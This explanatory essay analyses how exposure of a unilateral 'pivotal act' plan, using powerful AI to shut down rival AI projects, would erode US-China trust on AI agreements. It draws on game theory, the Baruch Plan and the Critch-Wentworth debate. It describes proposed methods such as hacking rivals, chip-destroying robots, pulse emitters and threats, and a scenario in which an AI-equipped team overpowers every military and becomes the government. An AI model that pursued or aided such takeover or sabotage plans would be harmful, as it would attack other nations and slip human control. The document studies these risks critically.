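# How a unilateral AI plan would undermine trust in international AI agreements

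## What is a unilateral AI plan, and which agreements could it damage?

A unilateral AI plan is a plan by one company or state to use powerful AI to stop rival AI projects, or stay permanently ahead of them, without their consent. The idea comes from people who think that sufficiently advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. On that view, one careful developer building a safe system helps little, because a careless one may build an unsafe system a year later. Some of these people have concluded that whoever builds very powerful AI first should stop anyone else from building it.

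Others with the same worry look to governments. States could agree to limit dangerous development, check that each of them complies, and talk to one another in the meantime. The two approaches may interfere with each other. Exposure occurs when a rival state gains convincing evidence of a unilateral plan, through a leak, a defector, its own spies or a botched attempt. The rival might then adopt the "pretext reading" of AI safety, the belief that people who propose safety measures really want an advantage over the states they ask to accept them.

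The claim that a unilateral AI plan would undermine trust in international agreements is an untested prediction. No full unilateral plan has become public, so the evidence consists of models, weaker present-day cases, and comparisons with older programmes that turned out to be cover for something else. Most discussions treat the planner as American and the rival as China because those two countries lead in AI, but the same logic would apply if the roles were reversed.

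### Pivotal acts

The best-known proposal for a unilateral plan is the "pivotal act". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, coined the term. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference website, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Such an act has to change what determines humanity's chances. Curing cancer would be wonderful, but it would not qualify, because the danger from AI would be just as great afterwards. The definition is deliberately strict because researchers would otherwise be tempted to call their own work pivotal if it contributed indirectly to a safer world.

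Several of the examples on Arbital threaten nobody. One is to enhance human intelligence until the best minds are clearly smarter than anyone now alive. In another, an AI with limited powers copies the brains of fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies would experience decades or centuries in which to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. But the example people remember most is preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people), ideally for a limited time and with tolerable collateral damage.

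Usage of the term "pivotal act" has changed considerably. Until late 2021, "pivotal" covered catastrophes as well as rescues. The forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* attributes much of the later confusion to people who picked up the term from context and never read the definition. According to the explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?*, a human attack on a single AI laboratory might count as a pivotal act in ordinary usage, while Yudkowsky's meaning requires powerful AI to do the work.

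In the narrower common use, a pivotal act means shutting down all rival AI projects. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who opposes the idea, set out the argument for it in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) after hearing it from dozens of people. The argument starts from the premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care. On this argument, if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually, so the first group should use its AGI to develop the means of destroying everyone else's hardware. Critch mostly accepts the premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because outsiders and regulators could stop the other projects instead. The methods he has in mind for a pivotal act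 include hacking competitors and wiping their data, sending tiny robots to wreck chips without hurting anyone, running media campaigns to get competitors closed by law, and making threats.

By 2022, Critch had met at least a dozen people who sincerely believed this, and others who joked about it in ways that were hard to read. He saw no sign that OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic espoused it. One person's impression from that year is weak evidence of what anyone inside a laboratory intends now, but it does show that the idea circulates on public forums, where foreign intelligence services can read it.

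Defenders of a unilateral plan have reasons other than wanting a fight. A commenter under Critch's essay pointed out that people who discuss pivotal acts imagine a world much like the present one, where most organisations do not share their fear. Telling them to leave the job to the United Nations does not help if they cannot make the United Nations care.

Some plans are both pivotal acts and unilateral, but a plan can be one without the other. Enhancing human intelligence could be pivotal and have everyone's agreement, and a state could plan to get permanently ahead of its rivals without trying to save the world. Unilateral plans matter for trust because the other side has no say in them.

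### Sabotage, secret projects and open rivalry

Three kinds of plan are easy to confuse: a secret plan to disable rivals, a secret national project to gain a decisive lead, and an openly declared strategy of staying ahead. A rival would learn something different from each.

A secret plan to disable rivals is the narrow form of a pivotal act. A government that discovered such a plan would learn that it was a target. Any safety agreement it had made with the planner would then seem at best irrelevant to the planner's intentions, and at worst would look like a way to slow the government down until the planner's weapon was ready.

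In a secret national project for a decisive lead, a government gathers chips, money and researchers and tries to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up. The obvious comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Such a project need not involve an attack on anyone, so its exposure would be harder to interpret than the exposure of a plan to attack. A large enough lead would give the government the option of disabling rivals later, whatever it first intended, and a rival could not tell from a captured budget whether it would do so. If the government had promised to limit its AI development, the project would plainly breach that promise and be easier to interpret.

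Staying ahead in AI is openly declared American policy. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and Washington's main voice on AI talks with China, said in May 2026 that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). President Trump told Fox News that guardrails were a little hard to propose "when we are competing with each other" (interview reproduced in Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, joined in while Trump was in Beijing that May, publishing a paper that warned Chinese laboratories could close the gap to a few months by exploiting loopholes in export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and related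 technology abroad.

The United States announced on television that it wanted to stay ahead, and the Chinese government still agreed to AI talks during the same visit. Because that strategy was public, China's reaction to it is poor evidence of how it would react to discovering a secret plan. There is a wide gap between the open strategy and a sabotage plan, even if a cynic in Beijing might argue that the first already reveals American intentions and the second would only add the method. A country that wants to stay ahead of a competitor can be quite content for the competitor to go on existing.

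A company could also draw up a unilateral plan without telling its government, and the rival would then have to decide whether to believe the government's denial. Statements by American officials would make such a denial harder to believe. Bessent has called the three leading US developers very good partners of the government, and according to Fudan University, he disclosed that officials were consulting two of them, Google and OpenAI, about when to release new models.

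### What there is to damage in December 2026

No treaty between the United States and China limits advanced AI. There are only some official talks, one or two statements of principle, and many unofficial contacts. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outsiders, and Track 2 talks are between experts and former officials who have no government authority.

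The Track 1 talks on AI began with a summit at Woodside, California, in November 2023, where Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that experts from their governments should meet to discuss AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and recorded American concern about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to American "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The meeting produced no joint statement or joint project. Geopolitechs notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. This suggests that Beijing valued the talks largely as a way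 to steady the wider relationship. If so, any quarrel between the two countries could disrupt them.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again, in Lima, and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement sets out a principle, with few procedures for putting it into practice. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing has proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling the risk, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

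After Trump returned to office in early 2025, the second round of the Geneva dialogue never reached the agenda. According to AI Safety China, the governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years. This lapse was not caused by the exposure of a unilateral plan. Official AI talks can stop for lack of interest after a change of president, and any estimate of the harm exposure would do has to take that into account.

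US-China talks on AI nominally resumed in May 2026. Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, and on 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no matching announcement at the time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* treats this difference as significant.

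The two sides also described the purpose differently. Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had suggested a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover much more. The narrower agenda requires very little trust, because two governments can both want to keep a hacking tool from a criminal gang even if they deeply distrust each other. An agreement that limited what the governments themselves may build would require much more trust, so the pretext reading would harm it most.

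Since then the governments have set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, both agreed in September 2026. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged that AI remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement.

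Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues take place alongside these talks, as do contacts between AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

Treaties to cap or pause the development of advanced AI exist only as proposals, and their political prospects are poor even without a scandal. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the November gathering in Shenzhen to oppose global regulation of AI. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, an approach the United States has not endorsed. Exposure of a unilateral AI plan could make a treaty less likely, and could make governments less willing to accept verification, the methods parties use to check that others are keeping an agreement. This damage would be hard to observe, because nobody can know which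 treaties would otherwise have been signed.

### The argument in four premises

The case that exposure would damage all this has four premises:

1. Agreements on AI between rivals need some belief in the other side's motives.
2. Exposure of a unilateral AI plan would lower that belief.
3. The loss would spread from the planner to other people and institutions that argue for AI safety.
4. The loss would outlast the plan.

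The talks now under way partly support the premise about motives. Asia Society considers any US-China discussion of AI safety "vulnerable to concerns over intent, access, verification, security, and relative advantage". But intent is only one of these concerns, and a sceptic will say that good enough verification removes the need to trust the other side's intent.

Exposure of a unilateral plan can lower an official's trust only if the official has some to lose. An official who already sees every American safety proposal as a pretext would learn little from a leaked plan, but an undecided one might learn a great deal. Evidence of intended sabotage should reduce the undecided official's trust more than evidence of a large secret budget.

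Those two premises alone imply only that a planner who was caught would find it harder to make agreements, which few would dispute. The wider claim, that the plan would also damage expert dialogues, safety institutes and other countries' treaties, requires distrust to spread beyond the planner. This is the most ambitious step in the argument. An American professor who has argued for joint limits for years and has no part in the plan still talks about extinction and loss of control in the same words as the planners. Once the planners have used those words as cover, a listener in Beijing has less reason to take them at face value from anyone.

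However, some Chinese experts have concluded for themselves that AI poses serious risks, and they do not need to believe that Americans are sincere to keep worrying about them. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank in Beijing, published an essay warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. AI Safety China summarises it alongside similar views from other Chinese experts. These experts might still refuse to work with Americans on the problem.

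The loss could last longer than the only recent interruption in the official talks, which ended within about two years under the same American president who had let them lapse. In that case the Chinese government only had to forgive neglect, which is much easier than forgiving a plot.

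## Why would an agreement between rivals depend on beliefs about motives?

States keep agreements that benefit them, but a limit on AI development benefits a government only if its rival keeps it too. Each government has to choose before it knows whether the other will comply, so its decision may depend on whether it thinks its rival is sincere, as well as on its estimate of the rival's interests. Political scientists were debating this problem long before anyone proposed an AI treaty, and they disagree about how much of it comes from doubts about motives.

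### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account of how peaceful states end up in conflict. A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Window bars protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. British ministers could truthfully say that they wished nobody harm, but other governments still had to plan for what the navy could do.

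Jervis used the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau, to explain the problem. Hunters surround a stag, and they will all eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter ranks the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: everyone staying, catching a rabbit while the others stay, everyone chasing rabbits, and staying while someone else leaves. For states, the equivalents are mutual disarmament, arming alone, an arms race, and disarming alone.

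The hunt can fail even though no hunter wants to cheat the others. One man may worry that another has not understood the plan, cannot resist chasing a rabbit, or doubts a third man. If he says so, he makes things worse, because the others then expect him to leave the hunt. Similarly, if a government accused its rival of planning sabotage, even an innocent rival would expect the accuser to start hedging, and would hedge in turn.

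In Jervis's view, fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what the other side does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it would have time to respond, but Austria could not because it was surrounded by strong powers. People who expect advanced AI to give its first owner a decisive lead are in effect predicting that every other state will soon be as exposed as Austria was.

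Jervis also described a mistake that people planning a pivotal act could easily make. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, told a Senate hearing that the new NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Both men assumed that American intentions were obvious, so any Soviet objection would look like an admission of aggressive intent. Someone who plans to shut down only reckless AI projects may likewise think that only the reckless need worry, but a government whose data centres are on the target list will disagree.

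States can also mistake an aggressive rival for an insecure one. British governments in the 1930s worried so much about provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. An account of trust has to allow that suspicion is sometimes correct.

### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) thought that the security dilemma did not explain why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and some division of whatever they are fighting over would leave both better off. If two states really are stag hunters and both know it, they can talk the matter over, and he found it farfetched that they would fail to. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war may be out of reach because one or both would have an incentive to break it later.

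His example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The prospect of meeting again and again is the usual reason to expect selfish people to cooperate, but it doesn't help here because the victim of a shot in the back does not get another turn.

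An advantage from striking first can rule out a deal between states, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two states dispute something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 from fighting, whoever wins. State A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first, and with probability 0.4 if state B does. A can expect 0.7 minus 0.1 from attacking, so it will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.6. B wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks first, so it needs at least 0.5. Together they need at least 1.1, which is more than the 1 available. Fearon's general result is that no stable settlement exists when the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

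The same problem can arise when one state is growing stronger. A declining state may attack early because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia would clearly press harder there anyway. A state on its way to a permanent lead in AI would have the same difficulty. Even if its leaders had no wish to dominate anyone, they could not bind themselves or their successors to leave the advantage unused. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

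Fearon's model is a serious challenge to the idea that agreements depend on beliefs about motives. In the model, states understand each other's motives perfectly and still cannot trust each other, because the situation gives one of them a reason to cheat. If AI creates a situation like that, a rival learns little from a leaked plan that it could not have worked out from the technology.

But Fearon doubted that the extreme case, in which one side would always want to attack however the rivals settled their quarrels, is common. He did not find European leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they apparently put an extreme value on striking first. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages shrink the set of workable deals, which leaves less room for error about everything else. That includes a rival's motives, and Fearon accepted that uncertainty about them could make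 a commitment problem worse. So a technology that rewards the first mover may make a rival's apparent intentions matter more, as long as some workable deal remains.

### Trust as a probability

Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, centred his theory in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) on uncertainty about motives. He defined trust as a state's estimate of the probability that the other side prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the restraint of others. In his model, some states are stag hunters, and others are exploiters that prefer to arm while their rival disarms and will do so whenever they can. Each state knows its own type but has to guess the other's. Stag hunters therefore can't solve the problem simply by talking, as Fearon suggested they could, because an exploiter would make the same promises.

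Kydd's definition of trustworthiness depends on what a state prefers, not on whether its fears are genuine. An American planner might honestly expect uncontrolled AI to kill everyone, and for that reason prefer disabling Chinese projects to relying on a joint limit. This planner is untrustworthy in Kydd's sense. Officials in Beijing who read a leaked plan might refuse to sign an agreement because they thought the Americans' fear of extinction was a pretext, but they could also refuse while believing it was completely sincere.

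Kydd was optimistic that rivals could overcome mistrust. His model of reassurance has two rounds, with different amounts at stake. If the stakes in the first round are trivial, an exploiter will cooperate to set up a bigger betrayal later, so cooperation doesn't show that a state is trustworthy. If the stakes are too high, even a stag hunter will not risk cooperating. Kydd argued that however little the two sides trust each other at the start, there is a range in between at which stag hunters cooperate and exploiters do not, though very suspicious states have to begin with smaller stakes.

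Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. A computer paired the players at random and assigned each of them either cooperative or exploitative payoffs. Players knew their own type and the probability that their partner was the cooperative type, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. In the second round, a cooperative player earned $1 from mutual cooperation and nothing if betrayed. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice those of the second round.

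Medium stakes worked best, as Kydd's theory predicts, and players took costlier gestures as better evidence of good intentions. But the starting level of trust mattered much more than the theory predicts. When players began with only a one-third chance that their partner was cooperative, pairs of cooperative players failed to end up cooperating 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at medium stakes. Students playing for a dollar are very different from governments deciding about AI, and Yoder and Haynes set the level of trust by lottery, so nobody lost trust by discovering a plot. Still, the result suggests that a calculation which assumes perfectly rational players will, if anything, underestimate how hard it is to recover from mistrust.

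### A worked example

An illustrative calculation shows how exposure could end an agreement. One government, the doubter, is deciding whether to keep a joint limit on advanced AI. Its rival is either sincere and will restrain itself, or a dominance-seeker and will race. The doubter values the four possible outcomes as follows, though nobody has measured these values and real governments do not think in such units.

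| | The rival restrains itself | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The doubter restrains itself** | 3 | −6 |
| **The doubter races** | 1 | 0 |

As in a stag hunt, the doubter likes mutual restraint best but fears restraining itself alone. If it gives probability p to the rival being sincere, restraint is worth 3p − 6(1 − p) on average and racing is worth p. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when p is 0.75 or more.

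The doubter starts with a probability of 0.8 that its rival is sincere, which is high enough for it to keep the agreement. Then it learns that the rival has a plan to disable its AI projects. Suppose a dominance-seeker would produce evidence like this with probability 0.6, and a sincere state with probability 0.1. The evidence is six times as likely if the rival seeks dominance, so the odds of sincerity are divided by six, from 4:1 to 2:3, which is a probability of 0.4. Restraint is now worth −2.4 to the doubter and racing is worth 0.4, so it abandons the agreement.

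To return to a 0.75 probability that its rival is sincere, the doubting state needs odds of three to one, which is 4.5 times its current odds. The rival would have to do something that a sincere state is 4.5 times as likely to do as a state seeking dominance. An apology would not be enough, because both kinds of state would apologise.

If the agreement included verification good enough to catch cheating early, the doubter would lose 1 from a betrayal instead of 6, and the level of trust it needs would fall from 0.75 to one third. At a trust level of 0.4, the doubter still thinks the rival is probably a dominance-seeker, but restraint is worth 0.6 and racing 0.4, so the agreement survives the scandal.

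The agreement survives narrowly. If verification sometimes fails, or the rival finds a way to compromise it, the doubter again loses 6 on those occasions. At a belief of 0.4, the doubter can accept a failure rate of just under 7 per cent, compared with 20 per cent at 0.5 and 40 per cent at 0.6. At its original belief of 0.8, the failure rate did not matter, because the doubter would have kept the agreement without verification. Exposure has therefore made the agreement depend on inspectors who almost never fail, when before it needed none. The doubter may also raise its estimate of the failure rate, having just learned that the rival was planning to break into its computers.

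Verification can reduce the need for trust by reducing the loss from a betrayal. In this example, if a betrayal causes a loss of L, the level of trust required is L divided by L + 2, so no trust is needed when L is zero, and the doubter needs 0.9 when L is 18. Verification that cut the loss by three quarters, to 1.5, would not have saved the agreement at a belief of 0.4, because the level required would still be about 0.43. Jervis similarly argued that inspection can relieve immediate worries and give warning of trouble, but that even a perfect system cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later.

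### What the numbers decide in advance

The example reasonably illustrates how exposure could wreck an agreement, but it is not evidence that this would happen, because the starting numbers determine the outcome.

The result depends heavily on how much the doubter trusted its rival beforehand. At 0.8, evidence only 1.4 times likelier to come from a dominance-seeker would be enough to make it abandon the agreement. If it had started at 0.95, the same leaked plan would have lowered its trust to 0.76, and it would have kept the agreement. At 0.5, there would have been no agreement in the first place. With these payoffs, a leak of this strength changes the doubter's decision only if its trust beforehand was between 0.75 and about 0.95. Nobody knows whether any Chinese or American official's trust falls in that range, and the thin record of official AI talks does not suggest much trust.

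The 0.1 probability that a sincere state would produce such evidence is also debatable. Armed forces plan for many contingencies, and a government that wanted a joint limit might keep a sabotage plan in case the limit collapsed. If the probability were 0.3, the doubter's belief would fall only to about 0.67. That would still end the unverified agreement, but the rival could recover from it much more easily. An authorised plan with a budget and a date would justify using 0.1, but a junior official's memo would not.

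How much trust the doubter needs depends on how bad a race would be. The doubter gets 0 if both sides race, which assumes that a race would be disappointing but not catastrophic. Someone who thinks any race ends with an AI killing everyone would change that 0 to −6, the same payoff as being cheated, because everyone dies whether one side races or both do. Restraint is then the better choice at every level of trust, but only because the doubter likes mutual restraint best. If each government would rather race alone than restrain itself alongside its rival, and both racing is the worst outcome for each, the game becomes what Jervis and others call Chicken. Each side then wants to convince the other that it will never back down, so that the other has to. Shared fear of AI could make trust less necessary between governments that prefer mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt, but it could tempt governments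 that want the lead for themselves to exploit each other's fear.

Trust would stop mattering if the doubter in the original table valued racing alone at 4 instead of 1. It would then be a dominance-seeker too, preferring racing alone to mutual restraint, and without some penalty for cheating, no belief about its rival would make it hold back. Governments may well see a large lead in AI this way. Such a government would act on its interests whatever it believed about its rival's motives, and the exposure of a rival's plan would give it a good excuse for what it already intended to do.

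### The Baruch Plan

Those two kinds of government are hard to tell apart from outside, which is why historians still argue about the Baruch Plan of 1946. In that plan the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under international control.

The offer began as a report by committees under Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the committees deliberately left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the scheme as relying on transparency and cooperation ahead of punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, accepted most of it but insisted that violators face "immediate and certain" punishment, and that no member of the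 Security Council be able to use its veto to escape. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946.

The order of events was as important as the penalties. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the plan, the United States would guarantee the elimination of its own stockpile once the new authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its chance of a weapon first and rely on an American promise to disarm later. The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, which draws comparisons with AI, calls that a "pinky promise". This is an example of Fearon's commitment problem, because the United States would have been in its strongest position exactly when it had to keep its promise, and a later president could have found reasons to delay.

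Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the steps in the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, destroy all existing ones within six months. International control would follow. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet side argued that fair negotiation was impossible while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others into accepting the plan. It also refused to give up its veto and objected to automatic sanctions. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the whole plan before the UN General Assembly as a device for preserving the American monopoly. The Soviet side had not needed a leak to interpret the plan as a pretext.

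In Time's summary, the Russians objected that inspection could not be reconciled with national security. But the cables between Molotov and Stalin in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that the Soviet position shifted that autumn. On 12 October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 9 November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies.

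The commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto that day, according to Peter Kihss's story for the *New York Herald Tribune*, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union still had its veto in the Security Council. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) concluded from these years that radical schemes of control can win broad support. Baruch's proposals had broad support in the commission, but not from the Soviet Union, whose support they needed.

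Those who blame Soviet interests have good evidence. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Carnegie Endowment argues that, with his own weapon in sight, he was not going to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. The Wilson Center reads the cables similarly, saying that careful attention to the negotiations does not mean Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or desirable. On this reading, the new interest in inspection was good public relations, because criticising the plan while offering a coherent alternative helped deny the Americans any political benefit from their bomb.

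Those who blame suspicion for the plan's failure can point to its terms. Baruch added penalties that the earlier report had left out for fear of giving offence, and the timetable let the Americans keep their atomic weapons until the final stage. Historians still dispute whether Washington ever seriously expected the plan to pass. If it did not, Molotov was at least partly right about American motives.

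Gromyko's recollection, forty years later, does not settle whether Stalin wanted the bomb at any price or would have preferred a world without atomic weapons but was sure that the Americans would cheat, though people usually cite it for the first reading. Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, but in the next sentence he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The first remark describes what Stalin wanted, and the second describes what he expected of Truman. With either motive, Stalin would have built the bomb in secret while calling for abolition in public, so the behaviour recorded in the archives does not show which one he had.

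In his book's history of the early Cold War, Kydd sided with the view that a security-minded and initially trusting United States faced a Soviet Union that might well be expansionist. His theory is slightly at odds with this view, because in his model stronger states are more likely to be expansionist, and the United States, the only state with the atomic bomb, was the strongest in 1946. A Soviet official who applied Kydd's reasoning would have had grounds for suspicion before reading Baruch's proposal.

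## Can a secret plan do damage before anyone acts on it?

Soviet officials condemned the Baruch Plan as a tool for American dominance, though they had uncovered no secret scheme. If suspicion can grow that easily, a real scheme might do harm well before anyone could prove it existed. Andrew Critch made this argument about AI laboratories in his 2022 essay on pivotal acts, and he thought the harm would begin with the people planning the act.

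### Critch's case against the intention

An institution that planned to shut down its rivals by force would have to hire people who could tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Critch predicted that they would deal badly with outsiders, who would stop wanting to work with them, and that they would come to distrust one another. As the team grew, a recruit with conventional opinions would start to look like someone who might abandon the plan. In a follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch added that a chief executive whose staff will violate other companies' property for the greater good has to wonder whether one of them will slip out with a thumb drive and turn the company's own AI against it.

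He also expected that once a team had the powerful technology, it would act rashly, because it would feel pressure to use the technology before competitors could defend themselves or stop the team. That pressure would make it harder for the team to judge whether an untested AI is safe.

Competitors would also react. If one laboratory plans to close all the others, a competitor that finishes second loses its whole project, so everyone has more reason to hurry and take risks. Employees who change jobs would spread the fear by taking what they know with them. Competitors might also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt people. They might then rush to carry out a pivotal act of their own.

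These are predictions, and Critch had no laboratory with such a plan to study. Some depend more than others on the secret getting out. A perfectly kept secret could still damage a team from within, but it would not frighten a competitor or make other countries trust a government less. Critch argues that turnover causes secrets like this one to leak gradually. A rival may therefore become afraid years before it has any proof.

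Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI had leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation was building one unsafely. One candidate is a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that wrecks electronics. However, he opposed AI laboratories planning to build such weapons themselves. The distinction is sensible, but it would reassure a rival state only if that state had some say in which nations count as irresponsible.

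In his follow-up essay, Critch proposed sharing the work among many actors. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. He admitted that the coordination would be very difficult and did not predict success, but he thought piecemeal change would be safer and cause less alarm than one laboratory preparing to change the world by itself.

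Yudkowsky replied under the essay that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters and monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had talked about burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI, "to be frank about these things being scary". This is a good objection to the emitters but a weaker one to the idea of sharing the work, because a country that installs emitters on its own soil under its own officers has consented, unlike one whose chips are melted overnight. Still, a scheme that covered only willing countries would leave the others free to build what they liked, and its members would eventually have to decide whether to coerce them.

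### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, answered Critch's first essay in the comments. He was willing to suppose that intending a unilateral act would cause problems, but he denied that listing them settled the question. In his view, an opponent of unilateral acts has to show either that such an act would be so bad that people should accept a much higher risk of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for one would not reduce that risk much more than aiming for joint action would. Wentworth thought Critch had not attempted this comparison. He estimated that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react.

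Much of this rests on pessimism about governments. Critch hoped that AI labs could demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help bring in regulation. Wentworth pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The world had not banned it, even though regulators had plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for a ban. He considered it an easier case than AI, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and nobody stands to make a fortune from the research.

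Critch responded that Wentworth was still analysing the act without considering the intention that has to come first. He argued that nobody can build a project capable of such an act without causing fear and panic along the way. Wentworth said he saw the argument, but the comparison was still missing.

He was right about that, and some invented numbers show how much it matters. Suppose that governments have a 1 per cent chance of stopping dangerous AI together if nobody plans a unilateral act. A plan with a 10 per cent chance of success is then much better than no plan, even if its existence makes agreement impossible. Now suppose that governments have a 20 per cent chance, and that the plan halves it. The plan succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and governments have a 10 per cent chance in the other 90 per cent of cases, so the total chance of success is 19 per cent. That is slightly worse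 than having no plan, even without counting the wars or accidents that a failed attempt might cause.

The harm to trust that Critch described is decisive only if agreements have a reasonable chance to begin with. Wentworth gave a reason to think they don't, but he gave much less reason to think that a unilateral act would work, and other commenters challenged that claim.

One critic asked what the successful team was supposed to do after melting the chips. Every government would treat the team as an enemy. Unless the team could defend itself militarily, governments would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and resume the race with more hostility than before. The team would therefore need an AI that could defeat every country's armed forces, and would probably have to become the government itself. Building an AI that could do all this safely might be little easier than building a fully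 aligned superintelligence, but a pivotal act was supposed to be attractive because it required less. A defender of pivotal acts replied that melting the chips would count as a pivotal act only if something also prevented people from making more. The defender suggested mass persuasion by AI, or durable microscopic machines that destroy GPUs and do little else, but did not describe either as realistic.

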